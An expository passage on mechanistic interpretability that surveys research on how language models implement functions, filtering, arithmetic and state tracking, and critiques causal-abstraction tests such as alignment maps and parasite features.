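3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measure how far this restores the right answer.

In GPT-J, an open language model, the ten attention heads with the largest effects across many tasks were mostly in the early and middle layers. Researchers can extract a compact vector for a task from such heads and add it to the model's activations to make it perform that task. The vector is more like a function's name than its code, because it identifies the task and the rest of the network carries it out.

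*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads in this way on 37 language tasks and treats function vectors as a different mechanism from induction heads. The two are easy to confuse because the ten heads in GPT-J attended to the examples much as induction heads would. However, some of the ten did not show this pattern on other texts with repeated tokens.

The shuffled prompts test whether a vector can replace the information that the examples normally supply. But these prompts have the same layout as the ones that produced the vector, so success on them does not show that the model represents the function in the same way when a prompt describes the task in words or presents it as a multiple-choice question.

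### Filter heads

In programming, a filter takes a list and a condition, called a predicate, and returns the items that meet the condition. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found a small number of attention heads that work similarly. The heads' queries encode the predicate, and the heads select from items elsewhere in the text.

Suppose a prompt lists a violin, a plum and a hammer and asks for the fruit. If the query represents "is a fruit", patching it into a run on a different list should make the model select the fruit there, even if the second prompt asks for a vehicle. Programmers expect to reuse a function on new inputs, and Sen Sharma and colleagues report that extracted predicates do carry over to other lists, including lists in different formats and languages, and even to different tasks.

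Models sometimes also filter by checking each item in advance and storing the result as a flag in that item's activations. This is easiest when the question comes before the list, because the activations at an item cannot depend on later text. The query then only has to match the flag, so moving the query to another list should not transfer the original predicate. Both strategies can give the same answer, so a researcher who has found a filter head on one kind of prompt still has to check which strategy the model uses on another.

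## Arithmetic and state tracking: one algorithm or many heuristics

Addition has a standard program to compare a model with, unlike most of the behaviours in the last section. The school method for adding 36 and 59 is to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method works for numbers of any length, and researchers can calculate its main variable, the carry, for every sum. They can therefore check whether a model follows the same steps or gets its answers in another way.

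The main studies of how language models add used models from 2024 or earlier and had them answer without writing out any steps, so their accuracy figures don't indicate how well current models calculate.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 models have a single token for every number below 1,000, so they don't receive the digits separately. To find the arithmetic circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on a prompt that had a different answer.

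Six attention heads were enough for addition. Three of them are also used for the other operators: one copies the first number to the final position, one copies the operator and one copies the second number. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer at that position. When everything outside the circuit was set to average values, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance across the four operators, measured by the logit of the right answer.

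Only about 200 neurons in each of the later MLPs, or 1.5 per cent, were necessary. When Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's value for every pair of numbers, they found that many neurons follow simple rules:

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The answer has a 6 in the tens place |
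| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same, so a subtraction gives 0 |
| Several results (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

A neuron counted as following a rule if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped by at least 60 per cent with the prompts the rule covers. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator followed at least one rule. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list of possible rules is long enough that some neurons may fit one by coincidence. The list includes ranges of several lengths and remainders for 11 different divisors.

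The ablations are more convincing. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. They also found that removing neurons whose rules matched a given prompt reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in the finished model and at every earlier stage of training they tested.

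"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the language models it studies do arithmetic by combining many memorised rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by memorising every answer or running a general algorithm.

### How overlapping rules pick out one answer

Take 187 + 67, which equals 254. One neuron in layer 31 of Llama3-8B raises the logits of the numbers from 250 to 259 more than those of any other numbers. Another, in layer 17, responds when a number leaves remainder 2 on division by 5, as 187 and 67 both do. Later neurons could use this to promote answers that leave remainder 4. Both numbers are also odd, so a third rule could promote even answers. If each rule adds one point, the scores are:

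| Candidate | 244 | 252 | 254 | 259 | 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 250 and 259 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remainder 4 on division by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each rule allows many answers, but only 254 satisfies all three. The real circuit has thousands of neurons of different strengths. Their rules overlap, which helps explain why removing one rule often leaves the answer unchanged.

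A model can also get a sum wrong when it has all the rules it needs. If the range neurons respond only weakly to 187 + 67, the logits for 244 and 264 come close to the logit for the right answer, 254. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but together those neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less.

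### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from nearly the same models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They began with how the models store numbers and found that nine quantities describe a number *a* below 100 well:

- the number *a* itself
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

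For each value of T, the numbers go round a circle once every T steps. They also move along a line as they increase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix.

To test this description, they ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activations at the first number with values calculated from the helix formula for a different number. This raised the logit of the new sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial formula. The helix did not work when they shuffled the numbers before fitting it, so it isn't flexible enough to fit any data.

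In their account, GPT-J then adds in three steps:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the final position.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this method with the Clock, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described in a toy network for modular addition. The evidence is good for the first and last steps, but they could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices. That gap matters because the Clock differs from a rival algorithm, the Pizza, in this step. The helix for a + b also fit less well in Llama3.1-8B, and they think this model probably uses other methods as well.

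Circles may help because storing numbers only along a line would require great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers by their positions on it. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997), but for answers below 100 this method was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

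In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used a replacement model, which substitutes more readable components for the network's MLPs, and found two main parallel paths. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the answer's last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

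The last-digit path relies on features that act like entries in an addition table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". This intermediate step is needed because no single neuron can go straight from the two numbers to "the sum is 5". Before its non-linear step, a neuron adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those two sums involve the same four contributions.

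Interventions supported the division into two paths. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for the 9 produced 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. The description is better at predicting which part of the answer will change than what the new digit will be.

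When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. They traced the same approximate and last-digit features on that prompt. They interpret this to mean that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data but learned to add through a separate process, so its explanation need not match its calculation.

### Reusing the same neurons

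A function should work wherever a program calls it, and some of these components come close to that. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

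Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the same kind of reuse among the heuristic neurons of three Llama 3 models. They gave each model the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of addition and subtraction errors.

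This is good evidence that the formats share their final steps, but weaker evidence of what caused the original mistake. Naganna and colleagues copied activations from layers where the answer is already readable, so the patch may have just supplied the answer. The model could have failed earlier, when working out which numbers to add.

### Rival accounts or different levels

The helix and the heuristics are largely compatible. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 and responds only above a threshold will respond to certain last digits. Neurons that read the circles with periods 2 and 5 in the same way will respond to certain remainders, and those that read the largest circle or the line will respond to ranges of numbers. On this reading, the helix describes the variables and the heuristics describe the operations that neurons carry out on them. Claude 3.5 Haiku groups similar operations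 into two paths, one for the size of the answer and one for its last digit.

Some disagreement remains over how much of the mechanism wave-like features explain. Nikankin and colleagues consider them only part of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for answers that start with 9, and a few waves cannot describe these features. In GPT-J, replacing the values of the most important neurons with fitted waves preserved only about 75 per cent of their performance.

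There is also a dispute about what counts as an algorithm. "Add the angles on four circles" briefly describes how the model computes every sum in the range, but it leaves out much of what individual neurons do. A catalogue of thousands of rules describes the neurons more closely, but it is hardly shorter than the network, so a person could not use it to work out an answer by hand. Heuristics and exact calculation may also coexist in one model, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes, although it found that a combination of heuristics explained models' behaviour better than the alternatives it tested.

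### What the errors reveal

The accounts lead to different expectations about wrong answers:

| Account | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| School method with missed carries | Ten too low, and only when the last digits add up to 10 or more |
| Helix | Ten too low or ten too high |
| Bag of heuristics | Mistakes on sums where the matching neurons give the right answer too little support |
| Two paths | Wrong last digit if one path fails, wrong size if the other does |

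The prediction for the helix follows from its circles if a model scores each candidate by adding one cosine per circle, as the toy networks do. For 36 + 59, the right answer, 95, scores 4.00, while 94 and 96 score only 1.12, mainly because they are even and 95 is odd. But 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they match 95 on the three smaller circles and are only a tenth of a turn away on the largest.

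GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. It got 19.5 per cent of two-digit sums wrong. Of the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7 per cent were ten too low and 27.9 per cent were ten too high. The low answers were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, so missed carries don't seem to explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the excess of low answers to a general bias towards smaller numbers in the model's logits.

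These errors are evidence against the school method (the next section describes a more direct test), but they don't distinguish between the helix and the heuristics. In the worked example, weak range neurons would also make 244 and 264 the most likely mistakes. The heuristics account could in principle predict which sums a model will get wrong, but the difference in support between right and wrong answers was too small for reliable predictions.

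### Tracking a changing order

State tracking means keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes, such as the order of cards during a shuffle. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the current order after every rearrangement.

The obvious program applies one rearrangement after another. If each took a layer, 100 of them would need 100 layers. A faster program uses the fact that neighbouring rearrangements can be combined first:

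a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄).

After one layer, each position holds the combined effect of the last two rearrangements. Each further layer doubles that number, so seven layers cover 128, which is more than enough. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

Some models instead seemed to begin with a shortcut based on parity. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Three objects have six possible orders, and knowing the parity rules out three of them. These models computed the parity in their early layers and then used something like the associative algorithm to choose among the remaining orders.

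Li and colleagues distinguished the two mechanisms by changing the first rearrangement and then restoring the original activations up to some position in one layer. Under the associative algorithm, the stretch they have to restore should grow exponentially with depth, because information from the start of the sequence has moved further along. Some models showed this pattern, but in others, restoring part of the sequence in the middle layers recovered some information about the order but not its parity. Parity was also easy to read from the early layers of these models, and some of their attention heads focused mainly on rearrangements with odd parity.

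The mechanisms also produce different errors. In the parity-based models, parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the full order did. If the right order is ABC, there should therefore be a range of sequence lengths at which such a model's mistakes are BCA or CAB, which have the same parity as ABC, and not ACB, which has the opposite parity. In the other models, parity and order began to fail at the same length, and this length was usually longer than the parity-based models could handle. Identifying the mechanism therefore helps predict when a model will fail and what mistakes it will make.

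Changing only the order of the training data could change which mechanism a model learned. Training a model to predict parity first reliably led to the parity-based mechanism. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model applied the rearrangements one at a time. They caution that a model could match all these patterns without running exactly the proposed algorithm, and that models may track situations described in ordinary text differently.

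### Information that is present but unused

In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step, much as the weather affects whether people carry umbrellas. Because the state can't be seen directly, the best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a probability for each possible state, together called a belief, and update it after every symbol.

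In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on sequences from 75 such processes. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences got longer, but no single standard algorithm matched the models' predictions in every setting.

Dai and colleagues then looked for the ideal belief inside Qwen-3-1.7B. In one process, the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were unreliable, so good predictions required combining many observations. They could read the belief from the model's first three layers with a linear formula. But when they patched activations from a sequence with a different belief into these layers, the prediction did not move towards that belief, even when they replaced the whole residual stream at one position. The same patch worked in later layers. The early patches may have failed because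 they changed only one position, so later attention heads could still collect the original symbols from the others.

The information the model used also depended on the process. In two contrasting processes, predictions based only on the latest symbol were easy to read from the activations. Patching them had almost no effect in the slow, noisy process, but in the other, where each symbol almost revealed the hidden state, it worked nearly as well as patching the ideal belief. The representation with the strongest effect across both processes was a weighted combination of the last few symbols. A model that relies on only the last few symbols should make errors when the important evidence is older. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use approximations of this kind even where a longer memory would give better predictions.

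In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences less well, the ideal belief was again easy to read, but patching failed in every layer.

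## Testing whether a network runs a given program, and how the test can mislead

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers guess which variable a model uses, move its value from one input to another, and check whether the output changes as they expect. Causal abstraction generalizes this method into a test for any program expressible as a graph of variables. Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks from earlier theory about causal models. The test is harder to pass than a comparison of outputs, but a network can pass it without running the program.

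### Swapping one variable between two inputs

In the graph, the input nodes hold the input, the output node holds the answer, and the nodes between them hold the program's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine the test on a task that Geiger and colleagues had used before:

(x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4)

Each x is a list of four numbers, and == checks whether two things are equal. The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. One program for this task computes two variables, *left* (whether x1 equals x2) and *right* (whether x3 equals x4), and then checks whether they are equal.

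Suppose the network runs on the base input A, B, C, C, where each letter stands for a different list of numbers. A researcher takes the value of a variable from a second input, D, D, E, F, and inserts it into the first run. The program gives these results:

| | *left* | *right* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: A, B, C, C | false | true | false |
| Second input: D, D, E, F | true | false | false |
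| Base input with *left* swapped | true | true | true |
| Base input with *right* swapped | false | false | true |
| Base input with both swapped | true | false | false |

The single swaps are informative because the correct output for both inputs is "false". If the network outputs "true" after a swap, it can't have copied that output from either run.

Another program stores a copy of x1 and computes everything else in the final step. Swapping its variable replaces A with D, which does not equal B, so the output stays false. A third program computes *left* before the final step but not *right*. It predicts the same output as the two-variable program for every swap of *left*, but it doesn't imply that the network stores *right* anywhere.

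### Finding where the network stores a variable

To run the test, a researcher has to know which part of the activations to swap. Swapping neurons often won't work, as the rotated version of the max network shows. Its input neurons hold u = 0.6a + 0.8b and v = −0.8a + 0.6b. For a = 6 and b = 5, u is 7.6, v is −1.8 and the output is 6. If we replace a with its value from another run, in which a = 1 and b = 2, while b stays at 5, the output should be the larger of 1 and 5, which is 5.

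Copying the neuron u from the other run gives u = 2.2 and v = −1.8. The network then outputs 2.76, which is wrong because u mixes a and b. If we instead convert u and v to a and b, replace a with its value from the other run, and convert back, we get u = 4.6 and v = 2.2, and the network outputs 5.

The conversion is an alignment map, a reversible transformation of a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. If the map is right, one group of coordinates holds one of the program's variables and nothing else. Here it is easy to work out by hand. For trained networks, Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which learns the map. The researcher

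1. decides how many of the new coordinates each variable gets;
2. applies the map to the activations from two inputs, swaps the coordinates for one variable, and undoes the map;
3. lets the network finish its calculation;
4. adjusts the map by gradient descent to make the network's output match the program's, and repeats this for many pairs of inputs.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps after which the network gives the output the program predicts. For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on another 10,000. Guessing would score about 50 per cent because there are only two answers.

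The result depends on what kind of map the search may use. The simplest map leaves the neurons as they are, so the search only chooses which ones to swap. The usual choice is a linear map that rotates or reflects the activations, based on the assumption that the network stores each variable along its own directions. A non-linear map can also bend and fold the activation space, and Sutter and colleagues used a small reversible neural network for this.

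### Why linear maps fail in the third layer

Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the equality task, and it is over 99 per cent accurate. With linear maps, the accuracy for *left* and *right* dropped substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. With non-linear maps, the accuracy for both was nearly perfect in every layer.

Sutter and colleagues say only that the information becomes harder to manipulate linearly in deeper layers. The structure of the network suggests a more specific reason. As they define it, a single linear step turns the third layer's activations into the scores for true and false. After a linear map and a swap of *left*, the score for true minus the score for false is therefore a sum, p + q. The swapped coordinates determine p and the others determine q. To follow the program, the network would need

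- p(left true) + q(right true) > 0
- p(left false) + q(right false) > 0
- p(left true) + q(right false) < 0
- p(left false) + q(right true) < 0.

The first two lines add up to a positive total and the last two to a negative one, but both totals contain the same four terms, so the conditions contradict each other. A linear map can satisfy at most three of them in this layer, no matter how the network solves the task. The network must have compared the two pairs before this point.

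A non-linear map avoids the problem because it can make the comparison itself. When the researcher undoes the map after a swap, this step can turn each combination of *left* and *right* into activations that produce the correct answer. With non-linear maps, the researcher therefore loses the clue that the linear maps' failure gave about where the network makes its comparison.

### Why any program fits any network

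Sutter and colleagues proved that this problem is completely general. If the map can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any program for the task, under five assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could number all possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts and digital images |
| No lost information | Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer |
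| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer |
| Enough room | The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the program's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer |
| Correct answers | The network solves the task when nobody intervenes |

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly lose no information, provided their numbers have unlimited precision. The third assumption fails for some language models, which cannot produce every token in their vocabulary, but this seems to be rare.

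The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. For example, the map could give each input its own number and write a version of that number into every new coordinate, so that the first input has the coordinates (1, 1) and the second has (2, 2). Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines the value of every variable that the program could compute from that input. Replacing the first input's first coordinate with the second input's produces (2, 1), which no ordinary input does. The map can therefore convert (2, 1) into any unused activations, including ones that lead to the program's answer. The proof uses such activations for (2, 1) and does the same for every other possible swap.

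Such a map contains the program's answers, so its success is not evidence of how the network works. The theorem shows only that the map exists, and training may not find it. In the equality task, even non-linear maps scored only about 50 per cent for the program that keeps a copy of x1. One of these maps could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99 per cent accuracy, but when trained on 1.28 million, it did not get above 55 per cent even on the training swaps. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

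### Aligning programs with untrained networks

For other programs, training did find maps that should not exist if the test were reliable. Sutter and colleagues applied the test to small networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the equality task. With the most complex map, the two-variable program still scored over 80 per cent. With simpler maps, it scored lower at first and improved as the network was trained.

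The next experiment tested the Pythia language models on identifying an indirect object. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The proposed program has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Swapping the variable's value should make the model answer with the other name.

Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn this task. The non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the program with all four models tested, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. The fully trained versions of the two smaller models scored somewhat lower than their untrained versions.

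For the smallest untrained model, the map's error stayed flat for thousands of steps during training and then suddenly fell, much like the grokking seen in modular addition. This suggests that the map was learning the task and the model was not.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may compute part of the answer themselves.

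### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment by Sutter and colleagues in which they knew which program the network ran. The task has three pairs of lists. If L, M and R record whether the first, second and third pairs match, the answer is

(L and M) or (M and R) = M and (L or R).

The two sides are always equal, but they correspond to different programs. The first program's variables are "L and M" and "M and R", and the second's are M and "L or R". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first program's variables in its second layer, and another network to store the second program's variables there. With linear maps, the program each network was trained to run scored about 100 per cent in that layer, while the other program scored about 75 per cent in one network and 65 per cent in the other. With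 non-linear maps, both programs scored almost perfectly in both networks.

Researchers can therefore use a linear map to distinguish between programs when the network stores its variables linearly. But they usually don't know whether it does, and this test can't settle the question because it assumes linear storage. If a linear map fails, either the network doesn't store the variable or it stores it nonlinearly. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which no linear map can straighten into a line.

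Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property instead of reading it from the activations, but a probe that is too weak may miss a property that is there. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, the field never agreed on how complex a probe should be. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect that the network stores the information linearly, and otherwise see no way to avoid weighing accuracy against complexity.

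### Testing the map on different inputs

The other remedy is to test the map on inputs that differ from those used to train it. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one worked reasonably well. The earlier success on the untrained model therefore seems to have depended on familiar names.

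This check is useful, but new inputs of the same kind can fail to expose the problem. The small untrained networks, for example, scored over 80 per cent on new random numbers. Sutter and colleagues say it is unclear why those maps generalise.

### Parasite features

Neither remedy is enough on its own. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, describes a way to pass the test with a linear map by linking two unrelated parts of a network. It begins with a program that no competent model of English should run. The program uses a singular verb if the subject of a sentence is masculine and a plural verb if it is feminine, so it would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

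Suppose a model chooses verbs correctly using a direction n, predicting "are" when n is positive and "is" when n is negative. Now add a neuron g that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" and has no connections to later layers, so it cannot affect what the model does. Consider two sentences with singular subjects, one with "man" and one with "woman", and let n be −1 in both.

A swap under a linear map measures how the two inputs differ in one direction and adds a multiple of that difference along another. The search could find a map that measures g and, for every unit of difference, adds 1 to g and 1.5 to n:

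| Swap | Difference in g | New n | Predicted verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "woman" into "man" | 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 | are |
| From "man" into "woman" | −2 | −1 − 3 = −4 | is |
| From one masculine subject into another | 0 | −1 | is |

The absurd program predicts these outputs, although the model never uses g. The map itself carries the signal from gender to number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output.

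Real models don't need an extra neuron for this, because they already represent the subject's gender, which they use to choose between "he" and "she". Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can find a parasite feature whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart, the inputs within each group are similar enough, and the outputs aren't too close to changing. A pure rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify the signal as the map above does, but they prove that it can still work under stricter conditions.

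They tested the gender program on Pythia-1B with a map that rotates all the activations and then applies a further linear step to two of the new coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Swaps made with this map had a strong effect on the verb, while those made with rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. In GPT-2 medium, however, rotations did just as well. At the best layer, a swap with either kind of map multiplied the probability of the verb the program required, relative to the other verb, by about 12.

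### A carry that passes the test

Nobody would seriously propose the gender program, so its success does little harm. A more realistic example comes from a benchmark for interpretability methods, which proposed that models might add two-digit numbers the way children learn to in school, with the carry as a variable. The error patterns discussed in the last section count against the school method, but swapping the carry tests it more directly.

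Adding 27 and 64 produces a carry, because 7 + 4 = 11, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't, because 8 + 1 = 9. If a model stores the carry as a variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should reduce the first answer by ten, from 91 to 81.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B, which gets about 99 per cent of such sums right. Using rotations, they could not find a carry that worked, which matched the benchmark's earlier result. Using the slightly more flexible map, they found one that controlled the tens digit in new sums, most strongly in layer 20. One would conclude from the interchange intervention accuracy alone that the model carries the 1.

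The map can produce this result even if the model doesn't use a carry. One direction in the activations distinguishes sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more from other sums, and another raises or lowers the model's answer. The map measures the difference between 27 + 64 and 18 + 11 along the first direction and uses it to shift the activations along the second, which lowers the answer to 81. This would happen even if the model never connects the two directions when it adds.

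If the method succeeded because the network uses a real carry, it should fail on programs that make no sense as addition. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested this by training maps for programs in which the carry changes the answer by some other number from 1 to 9. If that number is 3, for example, the swap should turn 91 into 88. Yet every one of these programs scored at least 96.6 per cent.

### Diagnosing a parasite feature

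The two adjustable coordinates of the map make it possible to draw a picture of what it does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations of randomly chosen prompts to points all over this two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed at each point. They compared the results with those for a real feature, the number of the subject in ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B:

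| | Real feature | Parasite feature |
|---|---|---|
| Where ordinary prompts lie | Singular subjects in the region that produces singular verbs, plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs | Both groups in a region where the output does not change |
| Direction that separates the prompts | Can coincide with the direction that changes the output | At right angles to the direction that changes the output |

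The carry and the gender program both matched the right-hand column. Sums with a carry were well separated from sums without one, but moving a prompt's representation from one group to the other within the central region didn't change the answer. The answer changed by ten only when the representation moved at right angles to that direction, away from the region where ordinary sums lie.

They also removed the two coordinates from layer 20. If the model's addition depended on this carry, its accuracy should have dropped sharply. Accuracy was 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for the intact model and an average of 99.12 per cent when they removed random pairs of dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model does not depend on the feature, though not proof, because other components can sometimes compensate for what an ablation removes.

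The right angle in the picture is also only a warning sign, because two unrelated directions don't have to be at right angles. Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't define exactly when two directions count as causally unrelated, but they think it is generally enough that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as gender and number, or that they don't interact in the model's computation. The ablation can't help with the gender program either, because the model doesn't normally do that task, so there is no performance for the ablation to reduce.

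Finding a parasitic carry doesn't show that Llama-3.1-8B lacks a real one, because the model could store a carry in a non-linear form that these maps can't isolate. The swap therefore neither supports the school method nor rules it out.

Testing on new words doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt described something as, for example, "impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment leading to "positive" and food to "negative". On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swapping the topic made the intended answer 37 times as likely relative to the other one. A parasite feature generalises well because both of its halves are real. In this case, the model distinguishes food from entertainment and has a direction that controls its answer.

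### Illusions in subspace patching

Parasite features extend an earlier dispute about whether patching along a direction can create an illusion. Both *Parasite Features* and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* summarise the dispute. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a case with two directions. The disconnected direction separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The dormant direction would affect the output, but it does not vary between ordinary inputs.

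Suppose the disconnected coordinate d is −1 on one input and 1 on another, while the dormant coordinate m is 0 on both. Patching along the diagonal between the two directions, from the second input into the first, changes (d, m) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because m is now 1, a value it has in neither run. Makelov and colleagues consider such a result unfaithful because it relies on a direction that later layers ignore.

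Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this can happen with a real variable too. Suppose an earlier layer stores a variable along the diagonal, so that the inputs lie at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and later layers read only m. Patching along the diagonal is then the right way to change the variable, even though half of the change is along a direction that later layers ignore. They also argued that the illusions may come from how Makelov and colleagues evaluated the patches, and that whether a patch counts as an illusion depends on how one defines a cause. Geiger is an author of both papers.

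The reply is convincing about the ignored direction, because using one doesn't by itself make a patch misleading. In this two-coordinate example, we can tell the illusion from the real variable by checking whether m changes between ordinary inputs. But that check would not catch every parasite feature. The direction that controls verbs varies in ordinary text because some subjects are singular and others plural, although it doesn't vary with gender. For this reason, Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described as a special case of a parasite feature, and attribute the fault to the link between unrelated directions.

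### More than one valid explanation

Even without such spurious links, the test may not single out one program. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several different parts of it. Sun and Toneva point out that the many-to-many relationship between circuits and algorithms creates the same ambiguity for researchers who start from a circuit and then try to interpret it.

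Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In the equality task, *left* and *right* could be replaced with variables that record whether the members of each pair differ. Comparing these variables gives the same answer, and every swap has the same effect, so no experiment of this kind could distinguish the two programs, which differ only in how true and false are labelled. The ambiguity matters more when the programs make different predictions about interventions and the map is flexible enough for both sets of predictions to hold, as in the task with three pairs.

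Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, consisting of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call an explanation faithful if the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's own, and they distinguish this from merely producing the same outputs. Their view is compatible with the results of Méloux and colleagues, because there could be one true explanation that the available experiments fail to identify. However, matching intermediate values would not exclude the parasitic carry. The activations contain information about whether the last digits add up to 10 or more, but there is no evidence that the model uses that information to change the tens digit.

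Sun and Toneva check whether two networks run the same program without having to name the program. Their method, described earlier for compiled models, relies on the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make altered copies of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, then check whether the network's activations are more similar to its own copy's or to the other network's. If both networks run the same program, the copy should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the copy is always closer, the score is 0.

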